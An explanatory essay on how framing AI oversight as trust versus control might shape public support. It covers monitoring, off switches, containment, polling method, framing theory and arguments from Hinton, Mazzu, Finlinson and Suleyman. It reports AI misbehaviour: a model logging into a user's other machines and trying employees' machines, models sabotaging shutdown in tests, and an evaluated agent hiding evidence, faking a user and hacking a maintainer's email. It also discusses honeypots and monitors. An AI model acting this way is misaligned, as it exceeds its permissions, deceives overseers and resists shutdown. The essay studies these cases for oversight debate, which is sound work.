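# How Trust-Versus-Control Rhetoric Affects Public Support for AI Oversight

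## What do trust and control mean in arguments about AI oversight?

Trust-versus-control rhetoric presents trusting artificial intelligence (AI), or the companies that make it, and controlling them as alternatives. A typical example is "we should build trust with AI instead of trying to control it". This rhetoric appears in debates about oversight measures, which are arrangements for people to watch, test, restrict or stop AI systems. It is hard to tell whether it makes the public more or less willing to support those measures, partly because "trust" and "control" can each mean several things and speakers seldom say which meaning they intend.

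The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Trust* cites the political theorist Russell Hardin's formula "A trusts B to do X." The sample sentence does not specify X, and B could be any of several parties. On the most literal reading, B is an AI system. For example, a hospital that lets a program sort X-rays with no second reader trusts that program to spot tumours. Control would mean having a radiologist check the results and being able to withdraw the program.

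B may also be a company, in which case trust means accepting its word that it has tested a model properly, and control means inspections, legal duties and penalties. In *AI and Trust*, the security technologist Bruce Schneier (2024) argues that laws should restrict the people and corporations that build and control AI, not the AI itself. He also warns that people may mistake AI services for friends, which makes it easier for the companies behind them to exploit users. Anthropomorphic language, which describes AI as having human abilities or traits such as thinking or wanting, makes that mistake easier to make. The phrase "build trust with AI" is a mild example because it uses the language of friendship for what may be a commercial relationship.

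The third relation is between citizens and government. If a law lets an agency halt a dangerous model, citizens have to trust the agency to use that power competently, and they control it through courts and elections. Someone who distrusts officials may want an off switch but object to a government holding it. The philosopher Onora O'Neill (2002), in *Without Trust We Cannot Stand*, argues that every guarantee is incomplete, so even elaborate checks ultimately depend on trust in whoever operates them. Controls on AI therefore shift trust from one party to another more often than they remove the need for it.

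"Control" has no settled meaning either. In *Reframing AI Loss of Control*, Chin, Chiodo and colleagues (2026) complain that even writers who discuss "loss of control" at length rarely define control. They define it as the ability to set plausibly attainable goals and reliably achieve them. Control in this sense comes in levels and depends on whose control is in question, so a company might have control in a situation where its customers do not. People can also have control without directly commanding AI systems, provided they can still get what they care about.

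Policy documents define loss of control more narrowly. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, quoted in *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (2025), describes it as humans losing the ability to "reliably direct, modify, or shut down a model". The 2026 International AI Safety Report, in a passage that *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (2026) adopts, reserves the term for systems outside anyone's control where regaining control is extremely costly or impossible. A failed off switch could meet the European definition immediately, but it would meet the report's definition only if control were extremely costly or impossible to regain. *The Loss of Control Playbook* (2025) also notes that some definitions refer to control while others emphasise oversight. Two people who both oppose "controlling AI" may therefore be rejecting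 different things.

### Monitoring, shutdown capability and containment

Three kinds of oversight measure are concrete enough to ask the public about.

Monitoring means observing what an AI system does, during testing or in use, to detect harmful behaviour. OpenAI tested a new monitoring system by replaying a small set of internal tasks in which a model had acted against its developers' intentions. The new system caught considerably more of these actions, and OpenAI judged the ones it missed to be low severity. In one missed case, the model found that a computing resource had disappeared, logged into other machines belonging to its user, and tried unsuccessfully to log into other employees' machines. A person or an automated system still has to act on an alert for monitoring to stop harmful behaviour.

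Shutdown capability, which pollsters call an "off switch" or "kill switch", is a dependable way to stop an AI system. OpenAI's *Control Room* describes a central system that tracks the jobs models are running across the company's research computers. The system halts model output within 35 seconds of a decision to stop or pause a job. Its engineers also built it to stop output if it goes down, so that the models don't keep running unsupervised.

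Containment limits what an AI system can reach, such as networks, accounts or equipment. In August 2026, SecurityWeek reported that OpenAI now requires jobs that execute model-written code to run inside stronger sandboxes (sealed-off computing environments). The company also redrew its network boundaries so that a breach of one job cannot by itself open a path to the internet or to internal networks. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, from November 2026, prioritizes containment during research and close monitoring once staff begin to use a model.

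All these examples come from OpenAI's account of its own systems. A reader who accepts the 35-second figure is trusting OpenAI, while OpenAI is controlling its models. This is one reason to ask which relationship a speaker means by "trust" or "control."

"Off switch" needs a further distinction, because there is more than one place to stop a system. The AI Policy Institute's *The AI Safety Majority* (2026), a report on a June 2026 survey of US voters, sets out three layers:

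| Layer | What people act on | Means of acting |
|---|---|---|
| Upstream | The specialised computing hardware that trains and runs advanced models | Licensing; hardware attestation, in which a chip proves what it is or what it is running |
| Midstream | The deployed model | Revoking customers' access, restricting abilities, graduated corrections short of a full stop |
| Downstream | The data centre | Cutting power, network connections or physical access |

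The layers differ in who can act and in how much else stops at the same time. In the middle layer, a developer can withdraw a single model from its customers, but this does not affect copies that outsiders have already downloaded. Cutting the power to a data centre stops every service in the building, including those unrelated to the dangerous model. Control over hardware may prevent a future system from being trained but be too slow for an emergency. Pollsters often call the off switch "guaranteed", which is a strong claim because the institute points to controlled tests in which models sabotaged instructions to shut down. The institute's own question did not specify a mechanism, so the 86% who agreed with it endorsed a goal, not a view on who should control the switch or where it should be.

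### Trust, trustworthiness and reliance

Trust is a person's willingness to rely on someone or something when doing so could go wrong. Trustworthiness is the quality that justifies such reliance, whether or not anyone actually relies on them. *The Importance of Distrust in AI* (Peters and Visser, 2023) defines reliance as a human decision or action that takes an AI's recommendation into account. One of the three is often present without the others. For example, a clerk whose employer insists on an AI tool relies on it daily but may not trust it. Peters and Visser use "overtrust" for relying on a system that is wrong and "disuse" for ignoring one that is right.

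Many philosophers think trust involves more than willingness to rely on something. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Annette Baier held that trust can be betrayed, whereas mere reliance can only be disappointed. For example, someone whose alarm clock fails to ring is disappointed but has not been betrayed. If Baier is right, much of what surveys record as "trust in AI" is really reliance, and a call to build trust *with* an AI assumes that the AI is capable of betraying us.

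Psychologists who study trust in machines often start from a definition by Roger Mayer and colleagues. As Peters and Visser quote it, trust is a willingness to be vulnerable to another party "irrespective of the ability to monitor or control that other party". Under this definition, trust does not depend on being able to monitor the other party, but a person who trusts may still do so.

Companies and governments commonly say they want to increase public trust, but O'Neill thinks this is the wrong target. "More trust is not an intelligent aim in this life", she said in a 2013 talk, according to VoiceTube's transcript. She thinks people should aim to place and refuse trust intelligently. In *What makes a Good Auditor?*, a 2009 speech to auditors, she argues more fully that trust is valuable to those who place it only if it is well placed, though misplaced trust can be quite valuable to swindlers.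 The investors who gave their savings to Bernard Madoff trusted too much, while parents who refused the measles vaccine trusted too little. A campaign that raised trust everywhere would have helped the parents but ruined more investors.

A poll showing high trust in an AI company is therefore no evidence that the company deserves it. O'Neill adds that trustworthiness is much harder to measure than trust, because untrustworthy people have to hide what they are. Audits and similar checks are supposed to give institutions a reason to behave well and give outsiders evidence for deciding whether to trust them. Independent tests of an AI model could do both, so someone who accepts O'Neill's argument can want both strict oversight and well-founded trust.

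However, O'Neill does not favor control for its own sake. Her 2002 lectures describe how targets and league tables pulled teachers and doctors away from their real work, while people reported trusting these professionals less and less. More checking does not necessarily produce more trust, especially when the public cannot understand the results.

### What a frame is

A frame is a way of presenting an issue that makes some considerations more prominent than others. A writer can change a frame in two ways. The first is to change the wording but keep the facts the same. "This monitor catches nine harmful actions in ten" and "this monitor misses one harmful action in ten" are equivalent, so a perfectly consistent reader would respond to both alike. The second is to change which considerations the text stresses. *Framing Theory*, a standard 2007 review by the political scientists Dennis Chong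 and James Druckman, is mostly about this second kind. It opens with a survey about whether to let a hate group hold a rally. 85% of respondents were in favour when the question began with the importance of free speech, compared with 45% when it began with the risk of violence.

Chong and Druckman describe an attitude as a weighted sum:

*attitude = v₁w₁ + v₂w₂ + …*

Each *v* is how good or bad a person thinks the proposal is in one respect, each *w* is how much that respect counts, and the weights add up to 1. Suppose someone rates a compulsory off switch at +4 for safety and −2 for its effect on useful services. With equal weights, the attitude is 2 − 1 = +1. A text that emphasizes accidents might raise the weight on safety to 0.75, which makes the attitude 3 − 0.5 = +2.5. A text that emphasizes interrupted services might reverse those weights, which makes the attitude 1 − 1.5 = −0.5, so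 the person now opposes the off switch even though their beliefs about it are the same.

Trust-versus-control rhetoric belongs mainly to this second kind. "Build trust with AI" and "keep AI under control" bring different hopes and fears to mind, and often different facts, rather than describing one policy in two ways. If a speech about control also includes a report that a model resisted shutdown, it changes the ratings as well as the weights, and any later change of opinion could come mostly from that information rather than the frame.

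*Real, but Limited* (Amsalem and Zoizner, 2020) combined 138 experiments on political framing and found medium-sized effects on attitudes and emotions, but negligible effects on behaviour. Effects were small in the more realistic studies, where people met competing frames. This last result is probably the best guide to framing effects in debates about AI, because the public hears both warnings and reassurances.

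### How to read polls, correlations and experiments

A poll measures how many people held a view when asked a particular question at a particular time. The AI Policy Institute polled 1,007 likely voters and reports a margin of error of 4.2 percentage points, so a result of 60% is compatible with a true figure between about 56% and 64%. That margin accounts only for chance. The participants came from online panels that people choose to join, and the institute weighted the answers to match the population on gender, race and ethnicity, education, age and past vote. Weighting cannot correct for other differences, such as an unusual interest in technology among people who volunteer for online surveys.

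The form of the question also affects measured support. An agree/disagree item presents one statement, and some people tend to agree with whatever they read, which inflates support. A forced choice makes respondents pick between two options, so the result depends on the alternative offered. In the institute's survey, 57% of respondents chose a ban on local data centres when it was paired with one alternative, but only 38% chose the same ban when it was paired with another.

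A correlation measures how closely two answers go together, on a scale from −1 to +1, with 0 meaning no linear relation. It cannot show that one causes the other. If people who trust AI want fewer rules for it, trust may have made rules seem unnecessary, but a general dislike of regulation or a job in the technology industry could equally produce both answers. Adjusting for age, party or occupation helps only with the influences researchers measured. The size of a correlation also matters, since 0.3 means that one answer accounts for just 9% of the variation in the other.

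A survey experiment can show cause and effect. Researchers randomly assign people to read different texts and then compare their answers. Random assignment makes the groups alike on average in age, politics and everything else, so a difference in answers larger than chance would produce can be attributed to the texts. It can still be unclear which part of a text caused the difference, and reading one text on a screen does not closely resemble months of exposure to news and advertising.

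Experimenters often report the size of an effect in standard deviations (SD), a measure of how widely answers spread. Suppose people rate their support for compulsory monitoring from 1 to 7, with an SD of 1.5. Those who read a neutral text average 5.0, and those who read a text about trusting AI average 4.7. The difference of 0.3 points, divided by 1.5, is 0.2 SD, which researchers conventionally call small (0.5 is medium and 0.8 large). The effect of a 0.2 SD drop on the percentage of people in support depends on how many supported the policy to begin with. If answers follow a bell curve, it would cut support from 50% to about 42%, but from 86% to only about 81%. An effect of ordinary size could therefore decide a political question when opinion is closely divided, but make little difference when one side has a large majority.

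The most useful experiment would randomly assign people to see AI oversight framed in terms of either trust or control, then measure their support for monitoring, shutdown capability and containment. Nobody appears to have published such an experiment. The available evidence varies in strength and consists of polls, correlations, and experiments on related questions.

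## Who sets trust against control, and are they opposites?

People who set trust against control are usually thinking about superintelligence, meaning future AI far more capable than any human. Some expect control over it to fail or backfire, so they want AI that cares about people instead. Others object that control could harm the AI. Some defenders of control argue that relying on a system nobody can stop is a gamble, while others argue that a system comes to deserve trust through controls. These arguments are about how people should govern AI, and they rest on analogy, theory and a few experiments. None of this work measures public opinion.

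### Control as a source of distrust

Mazzu (2024), in *Supertrust*, makes the most direct case against permanent control: "If superintelligence can't trust humanity, then we can't fully trust it". In pre-training, a language model learns patterns from a vast amount of text, and in post-training, developers shape its behaviour. The text includes years of discussion about keeping AI under control and a great deal about how people react when others try to control them. Mazzu infers that the model develops something like an instinct to distrust humanity before most safety training begins. A superintelligent system would then treat later efforts to contain or retrain it as a threat, and it would be clever enough to get round them.

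The proposed remedy is to build "familial mutual trust" into pre-training. Developers would order the training texts into a curriculum that begins with evolution, survival, humanity and family, and moves on to harder examples of mutual protection. The model would learn to see humanity as its mother.

To illustrate the problem, Mazzu asked three models (GPT-4o, Llama 3.1 and Gemini 1.5) how humans most likely intend to act towards a future superintelligence, how it would instinctively respond, and what it would then do. Each model got these linked questions 1,000 times and was asked for one-word answers. The models mostly answered that humans intend to control it. They then predicted responses such as distrust, fear and resentment, followed by actions such as resistance or retaliation.

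This is weak evidence. Each question builds on the previous answer, so starting with "control" already steers a model toward a familiar story about a machine that rebels. The answers show that the models can reproduce that story, not that they distrust anyone. A better test would be to train two otherwise identical models, only one of them on texts about permanent control, and compare how they behave. Mazzu says the argument rests on its logic and not on this illustration, but logic cannot settle whether talk of control makes AI more dangerous, because that is a factual question.

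Writers on "relational alignment" make a milder case. Suppose someone corrects an AI assistant's summary of her career and tells it that the correction matters to her. A week later it makes the same mistake. The mistake isn't dangerous, but she has less reason to rely on the assistant. These writers think developers pay too much attention to obedience and too little to whether a system remembers what people care about and repairs its errors. They offer this as an addition to safety work, so it gives no reason to drop monitoring or off switches. A considerate manner is also poor evidence of safety, since dishonest people can be considerate too.

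### Hinton's "maternal instincts"

Geoffrey Hinton, a Nobel laureate and neural network pioneer, also wants AI that cares about people, but he reverses the family roles, with AI as the mother. *The ‘godfather of AI’ reveals the only way humanity can survive* (Egan) reported his remarks at an industry conference in Las Vegas in August 2025. Hinton said companies' efforts to keep AI submissive were "not going to work". He expects capable AI agents to develop two subgoals, staying alive and gaining more control, and to find ways round people much less intelligent than they are. The only case he knows of a less intelligent being controlling a more intelligent one is a baby controlling its mother. He therefore wants developers to give AI something like maternal instincts. "If it's not going to parent me, it's going to replace me", he said, though he also said he did not know how to give AI such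 instincts.

This argument is strongest when applied to a system clever enough to change itself. A system that people merely restrain has a reason to remove the restraint, whereas one that cares about people has a reason to keep caring, because it can foresee that they would suffer if it stopped. Hinton thinks this would lead most caring AI systems to keep the instinct. But "most" may not be enough if a single exception could do irreversible harm.

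Hinton and Mazzu both compare the relationship between humans and AI to that of a mother and child, but Mazzu casts humanity as the mother and Hinton casts AI in that role. The comparison illustrates each proposal but gives no independent reason to expect either to work. Evolution produced maternal care over millions of years, and nobody has shown that training an AI produces anything as dependable.

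Hinton's version also has a drawback. He wants AI mothers rather than AI assistants because, as TechCentral.ie quotes him, "an assistant is someone you can fire" but "you can't fire your mother". If people could not dismiss a superintelligent system, they could not shut it down, and they would get what they need only as long as it kept caring about them.

Hinton also wants much more oversight of AI. Rogelberg (2025), in *‘Godfather of AI’ says tech companies should imbue AI models*, quotes him criticizing companies for lobbying against regulation and urging the public to press governments to act. BetaKit's *AI godfather Geoffrey Hinton says we must convince AI*, which covers a talk where he repeated the mother proposal, notes that he has called for a ban on developing superintelligence. In October 2026, he and the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio joined about 400 scientists in signing an open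 letter on containment. According to Constantin (2026), in *‘We’re creating alien beings’*, the signatories want a global organisation that would decide how securely developers must contain models with hacking abilities and keep a record of failures.

These positions are compatible because they concern different systems. Hinton says of present AI systems that "their main concern is not our well-being" (Ma, *'Godfather of AI' explains how humanity could end*, 2026). Systems without maternal instincts need to be contained. His doubts about control concern later systems. In November 2026, he compared a human supervising a much more intelligent system to a five-year-old supervising a very tough adult (Field, *'Sock puppets'*, 2026).

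Others disagreed with Hinton's proposal for different reasons. Fei-Fei Li, who runs the AI company World Labs, told CNN, "I think that's the wrong way to frame it," and called for AI that preserves human dignity and agency. Her objection would apply even if the AI mothers were perfectly kind, because a well-treated baby still makes no decisions. Emmett Shear, a former interim chief executive of OpenAI, preferred building collaborative relationships between people and AI over instilling human values in AI. A TechCentral.ie columnist called the mother metaphor sexist because it assumes that care and self-sacrifice are feminine.

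Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, said Hinton was proposing a simplified version of his own idea. According to TechSpot's *Godfathers of AI Geoffrey Hinton and Yann LeCun warn "maternal instincts"*, LeCun wants to hardwire AI so that it can only pursue objectives people give it, within guardrails. The Decoder's *Geoffrey Hinton urges researchers to design AI with nurturing instincts* lists empathy, simple rules such as "Don't run people over", and subservience to humans among these guardrails. Subservience is close to what Hinton said would fail, so the two men agree less than LeCun suggests.

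### Partnership with something people design

"Partnership" is an odd word for a relationship in which one side designs the other. Human partners already have their own hopes and habits when they meet. Parents shape their children, but they do not choose a child from a billion detailed profiles and then edit the one they chose. Developers choose an AI system's training texts and reward some of its behaviour over the rest, so if the system cooperates, that is partly because they trained it to.

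Mazzu proposes strengthening a model's internal representations of family trust while the model is still forming, so that it cannot later bypass them. This would control the AI's motives, which is more intrusive than an off switch that leaves them unchanged. The maternal instincts Hinton proposes for AI would work the same way. Much of the argument between "trust" and "control" is therefore about whether to control an AI's motives or its actions.

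An AI system's motives matter because rules leave gaps. A rule against stuffing ballot boxes does not prohibit other ways to rig an election, and a capable system told only to obey that rule may find one. A system that wanted the election to be fair would not need a complete list of prohibitions. But developers cannot simply write motives into a system. As Hinton pointed out in Toronto, training a system to give answers people like does not ensure that it pursues the intended goals. Designers have too much power over AI for "partnership" to be a comfortable description, but they still cannot be sure what they have made.

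### Whether control wrongs an AI

The objections so far concern human safety, but another concerns the AI itself. Kathleen Finlinson co-founded Eleos AI Research, a non-profit that studies whether AI systems could matter morally. In *Control, Cooperation and AI Welfare*, a talk to specialists in AI control, Finlinson (2025) argued that controlling a system with goals means trying to stop it from achieving them. Most theories of wellbeing hold that frustrating a being's desires is bad for it.

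The objection applies only if AI can have interests that count morally. Finlinson said an AI might have such interests if it is conscious or has "robust agency", meaning preferences and goals that are complex, general and reflective. In *Taking AI Welfare Seriously*, Long, Sebo and colleagues (2024), including Finlinson and the philosopher Patrick Butlin, see "a realistic possibility" that some AI systems will be conscious or robustly agentic in the near future. Researchers commonly think today's systems are unlikely to have any welfare. In *AI Welfare Risks*, Moret (2025) argues that restricting the behaviour of near-future systems could harm them, which puts welfare in partial tension with safety.

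Jeff Sebo and Robert Long, who co-wrote the report, debated the point at an Eleos conference, as Transformer's *The very hard problem of AI consciousness* describes. Sebo argued that a conscious AI would see control as prison for crimes that people fear it will commit, and interpretability research as broadcasting its innermost thoughts to its jailers. Long answered that a dog is better off in a house than a wolf is, because dogs' natures have changed to suit life with people. Human control, he argued, should also suit an AI that developers have aligned with human wishes.

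Long's answer depends on alignment having worked, but control matters most when alignment has failed. The idea of shaping a being to enjoy its confinement is also uncomfortable. Finlinson compared it to breeding farm animals that like factory farming, which she thought less evil than making animals suffer but still somewhat evil. An audience member said they would rather not be changed to suit someone else, even if it made them happier.

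Finlinson nevertheless defends control, partly because most moral theories allow self-defence against something that may try to destroy you. She compares the computing power behind frontier AI with estimates for the human brain and concludes that current systems, even if they matter morally, amount to at most 100,000 to a few million human equivalents. She considers factory farming a worse problem at present. Most AI systems that matter will exist in the future, so she thinks a peaceful transition could do more for their welfare than lighter restrictions now. A group or an AI that seizes power by force is unlikely to treat other minds well. *How do AI welfare and AI safety interact* quotes an interview in which the researcher Carl Shulman says an AI takeover could be even worse for AI welfare.

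The welfare objection is a reason to choose controls carefully. For instance, pausing and preserving a system would probably frustrate fewer of its interests than deleting it, though Finlinson notes that some systems might prefer deletion. Neither she nor Moret treats the objection as a reason to leave dangerous systems unsupervised.

### Control before trust, and control as a route to trust

Mustafa Suleyman, who runs Microsoft's AI division, argues that relying on an AI's goodwill without a means of control is a gamble. "You can't steer something you can't control", he wrote in a post that *Microsoft AI CEO* reproduces. He added that unless containment comes first, alignment is "the equivalent of asking nicely". He uses "containment" broadly. In an interview, Marketplace's *It's imperative and nearly impossible to contain artificial intelligence, expert says* (2023), he defined it as always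 being able to slow or stop a technology during its development or use.

The best argument for his ordering is that developers cannot be certain what goals a system has. Alignment makes a system safe only if it succeeds, whereas limiting what the system can access gives some protection even if alignment fails. Paul Christiano, a former OpenAI researcher who helped develop a standard method of training models on human ratings, described a case at the Toronto lectures that Field covered. During a safety evaluation by the UK AI Security Institute, an agent running Anthropic's Claude posted malicious code on GitHub, a site where programmers share software. When the software's maintainer got in the way, the agent hid evidence, created a fake second user to argue that its request was reasonable, and hacked the maintainer's email. Blocking the agent's access to GitHub and email would have prevented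 this, whatever its goals were.

The same case supports Hinton's worry, since the agent deceived a human supervisor. In 2023, an interviewer also suggested to Suleyman that he was arguing for containment while making the case that it is partly impossible. Suleyman and Hinton both think very advanced AI will be hard to control. Suleyman responds by making control the first priority, while Hinton looks for something that might still work if control fails.

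Even advocates of trust mostly accept that controls can help establish it. Mazzu's plan keeps "temporary" controls, like the limits parents place on a child until it shows that they can trust it. The paper also proposes a form of monitoring, using interpretability, the study of a model's inner workings, to verify that the trusting instincts are present. Finlinson sees control as a way through a dangerous period, after which people and AI should mostly cooperate, much as human societies have police but conduct most of their business without them. *Consider granting AIs freedom* argues for letting AI systems own the fruits of their labour, yet it calls control and AI rights complementary and endorses some controls. *Understand, align, cooperate* accepts that AI safety and AI welfare sometimes conflict but denies that people must generally choose between them.

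One real conflict between trust and control is over lying to AI. Researchers test whether a system would escape by giving it fake opportunities, known as honeypots. Finlinson also wants researchers to offer AI systems real bargains. They might promise a system that if it admits to having goals its developers did not intend, they will put it into hibernation but give it something it wants. An aligned system would prefer to carry on working, so accepting the offer would be evidence of misalignment. But a system will accept only if it believes the promise, and a habit of deceiving AI makes promises harder to believe. Finlinson would therefore permit fake chances to escape but never fake offers of cooperation. It is unclear whether an AI would recognise that distinction.

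### What research on people and firms adds

Management researchers have studied trust and control between companies for decades. *Between Trust and Control* (1998), by T. K. Das and Bing-Sheng Teng, identifies the two as distinct sources of a firm's confidence that its alliance partner will cooperate, and treats them as supplementing each other. A firm may feel confident because it thinks well of its partner, because it has a contract and inspection rights, or both. More of one does not automatically mean less of the other. The article offers a theoretical framework but no measurements.

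A later framework by Das and Teng divides trust and control further. Goodwill trust concerns a partner's intentions, and competence trust concerns its abilities. Behaviour control governs how the partner works, output control governs its results, and social control works through shared values and norms. The distinction between goodwill and competence is useful for AI because a medical system with no harmful aims might still miss tumours, in which case the remedy is to check its results. Hinton's proposal addresses only goodwill, so a superintelligence that loved people but was incompetent would still need someone to check its work.

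Control can also damage cooperation. Kosfeld and Falk (2006) tested this in *The Hidden Costs of Control* with a game between a "principal", who resembles an employer, and an "agent", who resembles a worker. The agent started with 120 points and chose how many to give the principal, who received two points for each one given. Before the agent chose, the principal could set a minimum or leave the agent free. An agent who cared only about money would give nothing if free and exactly the minimum if not.

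Most agents gave less when the principal imposed a minimum. Where the minimum was 10 points, agents gave an average of 23.0 when the principal left them free and 17.5 when the principal imposed the minimum. The drop was larger with a minimum of 5, from 25.1 to 12.2. But with a minimum of 20, agents gave more when controlled, 25.4 points compared with 17.4. Most of those who reacted badly said they saw the minimum as a sign of distrust. In this game, the weakest control was the most harmful because it signalled distrust without requiring much. In a similar game where the players had informal agreements, the negative reaction disappeared when the minimum bound both parties.

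These results may not carry over to AI. The players had feelings about fairness and the other person, which they could express by giving fewer points. An AI may have no such feelings. If it imitates them because it learned from human writing, developers may be able to train the imitation away, which an employer cannot do to a worker. Researchers can also run the same model thousands of times with and without a control and compare its behaviour. The minimum contribution also differs from an off switch because it affects every round of the game, while an off switch does nothing until someone uses it.

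The research probably applies better to the people who make AI. Engineers who see an inspection as an accusation might do the minimum it requires and stop volunteering problems. That would be a reason to design inspections well, and perhaps to give inspectors duties too. However, the experiment did not test companies or regulators.

### What an off switch is worth

A simple calculation shows where the two sides disagree. Let *p* be the chance that a system is safe, *r* the chance that the off switch works when people need it, *L* the loss from an unsafe system that nobody stops, and *c* the cost of having the switch. Without a switch, the expected loss is (1 − *p*)*L*. With one, it is (1 − *p*)(1 − *r*)*L* plus the cost *c*. The difference is what the switch is worth:

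*value = (1 − p)·r·L − c*

If the switch works 80% of the time and costs 2 units, the results are:

| Chance the system is safe (*p*) | Loss if it is unsafe (*L*) | Value of the switch |
|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 100 | 6 |
| 0.98 | 100 | −0.4 |
| 0.98 | 1,000 | 14 |

Confidence in the system is higher in the second row than in the first, and the switch is no longer worth its cost. Trust and control are substitutes in the sense that a given control adds less when the system is more likely to be safe. The third row has the same confidence as the second, but the switch is well worth having because the possible loss is ten times larger. The switch stops being worthwhile once *p* passes 97.5% if the possible loss is 100, or 99.75% if it is 1,000.

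Hinton makes the same point. He estimates a 10% to 20% risk that AI will destroy humanity within the next few decades, a figure that Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, dismissed as "not grounded on science". According to Constantin, Hinton replied that nobody would board a bus with a 10% chance of crashing. His argument does not require a precise figure, because when the loss is enormous, even people who disagree widely about *p* can agree that a switch is worth having despite its drawbacks.

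The formula assumes that adding a switch does not make the system more dangerous, which Mazzu disputes. Suppose that *p* starts at 0.90 and *L* is 100, so the expected loss without a switch is 10. If the switch works 80% of the time, it would have to raise the chance of an unsafe system from 10% to 40% before it did more harm than good. If it works only 30% of the time, a rise from 10% to about 11.4% would be enough. Mazzu's warning, like Hinton's, is therefore strongest for systems clever enough to defeat the switch. If a switch usually works, the distrust it causes would have to be very damaging to outweigh its benefits, and nobody has measured such an effect.

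### What a clean audit proves

Controls can supply evidence for estimating *p*. Suppose an observer is 90% confident that a system is safe, so the odds are 9 to 1. Suppose also that a safe system always passes an audit and an unsafe one passes half the time, so each clean audit doubles the odds that the system is safe. After five independent clean audits, the odds are 288 to 1, or about 99.7% confidence. If unsafe systems also always passed, five clean audits would leave confidence at 90%.

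The independence of audits matters as much as their number. If five auditors run the same test, and an unsafe system that passes it once will pass it every time, the last four audits add nothing and confidence stays at about 94.7%. A system that hides evidence, as the Claude agent did, could fool several auditors in the same way. Results also go out of date when a developer retrains a model or connects it to new tools, because the system is no longer the one the auditors tested.

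The two calculations can be combined. At 90% confidence and a possible loss of 1,000, the off switch is worth 78 units. After five good audits, it is worth only about 0.8. If the possible loss is 100, the switch is no longer worth having after the audits. In both cases, the observer has more trust and less need for control only because the system passed an earlier control that an unsafe system would probably have failed.

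People can reasonably trust a system instead of keeping a particular control when there is good evidence that the system is safe and the remaining risk is smaller than the burden of the control. This may soon be true of a tool that suggests film titles, but may never be true of a system that can break into other computers. People may also have to rely on a system because no control over it works, as Hinton fears will happen with superintelligence, but having to rely on it is not evidence that it is safe. A control gives people reason to trust a system when it could have revealed a problem but found none, and when people can see enough of the results to know this.

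## How do AI companies talk about trust and control?

OpenAI and Anthropic seldom present trust and control as alternatives. In their 2026 statements, both say people must stay in control of AI, and both want the public to believe that they are making sure of it. It is therefore more useful to ask what an outsider could do with each statement than to count how often "trust" and "control" appear.

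In some statements, AI companies ask for trust by describing their intentions or values, which readers cannot test. In others, they offer evidence, such as a measurement or an incident report, that is specific enough that someone could disprove it. In a few, they accept that someone they do not employ can examine their work and then block it, penalise them or publicly contradict them. These documents show how companies argue, but they do not measure how the public responds.

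AI companies can ask for trust while talking about control, as Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's chief executive and president, did on 30 November 2026. Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI Calls for Shared Limits on Superintelligence to Keep Humans in Control*, quotes them as saying they "would rather never build superintelligence" than surrender humanity's control over its future. They may well mean it, but nobody can check the promise now because OpenAI has not yet faced that choice. Suleyman's demand that containment come before alignment similarly sets an aim for the industry but gives outsiders nothing to measure.

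OpenAI offers evidence when it writes that its Control Room system "halts model output within 35 seconds of a decision to intervene". Anyone with access to the system could test this claim by timing it, but few outsiders have that access.

Anthropic came closer to accepting an outside check in September 2026. In *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, it announced that it would embed evaluators from several independent organisations, with access comparable to that of its own risk assessment teams. They "will verify safety practices, report incidents, and monitor key metrics". A bad report could embarrass Anthropic, though that is a weaker check than the power to halt a training run. The company also published its own figures on how much AI research is done by AI, how well people oversee its AI agents and how it divides its computing power. Those figures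 would be much better evidence if the embedded evaluators checked them.

### Belief, proposal and measurement in one plan

Altman and Brockman's OpenAI post, *People must remain in control of the future*, mixes all three kinds of statement. It begins with a "core belief" that AI should empower people and leave them in control. The two executives call this "both the reason to keep building AI and the reason to place limits" on superintelligence. But someone who shares this belief and doubts that any company can keep control could conclude that OpenAI should stop building AI.

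The post then proposes that AI companies agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human abilities. A company would have to show that its safeguards were adequate before passing each limit. The limits could loosen as safety techniques improve and people become more capable. Altman and Brockman argue that even "perfectly aligned AI" might be beyond human control if it were vastly beyond human understanding. In their view, good motives would not be enough, which contradicts the hope that a caring superintelligence would need no controls.

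Whether these limits would be an outside check depends on who decides if safeguards are adequate and what happens to a company that goes ahead anyway. According to *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026), OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, had proposed earlier in November that each company individually adopt common limits and commit not to cross one until it had reached a particular milestone in understanding and monitoring AI behaviour. A company that judges its own milestones is still asking for trust, even if every competitor makes the same promise.

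Pachocki's plan does offer something to measure. Its main yardstick is pretraining loss, which shows how well a model predicts text before developers train it further. If *p* is the probability the model gave to the word that actually came next, then:

*loss = average of −ln p*

*perplexity = e^loss*

A model that always gives the right word a probability of one quarter has a loss of about 1.39 and a perplexity of 4, as if it were choosing among four equally likely words. If that probability rises to one half, the loss falls to about 0.69 and the perplexity to 2. Companies could each agree not to train a model below a certain perplexity on a shared set of texts until they can monitor the resulting model well enough.

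Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied on 4 December by publishing Anthropic's own loss curve, noting that companies rarely share such data. Kaplan agrees with the aim and writes that "we must avoid recursive self-improvement without human oversight". Recursive self-improvement is a process in which AI systems build ever more capable successors. But Kaplan sees three weaknesses in using loss as the measure. Loss does not reflect reinforcement learning, the later stage in which models learn skills such as writing code and solving science problems, so it misses much of what makes a model capable. It is also easy to game. And a limit on loss would push companies to put more effort into reinforcement learning, which could let them build much more capable systems while obeying the limit.

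These objections are more useful to an outsider than a declaration of belief, because other researchers can test whether a model's loss tracks its capabilities. Both companies also have an interest in which measure is chosen, since it would affect whose models reached a limit first, and that is a reason to let someone else choose it.

### Rules that OpenAI writes for its models

The Model Spec is OpenAI's public description of how it wants its models to behave. Unlike the November proposal, it covers products that people already use. OpenAI revised it on 29 October 2026 around five values: faithfulness to human intent, harm minimisation, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care. *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* says that models should "exercise good judgment" when instructions do not cover a situation, while "remaining faithful to human intent and oversight".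 Users are therefore supposed to trust a model's judgement while keeping control of it.

Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, quotes OpenAI's attempt to reconcile these aims. A model that follows instructions only literally is little help in situations its users did not foresee, but one that "privately decides what someone 'really' wants" takes away their power to choose. OpenAI therefore wants the model to point out what users may have overlooked and let them decide. If a user asks it to send an angry email, it can mention that the user might regret it, but it should not treat its guess about that regret as the user's decision.

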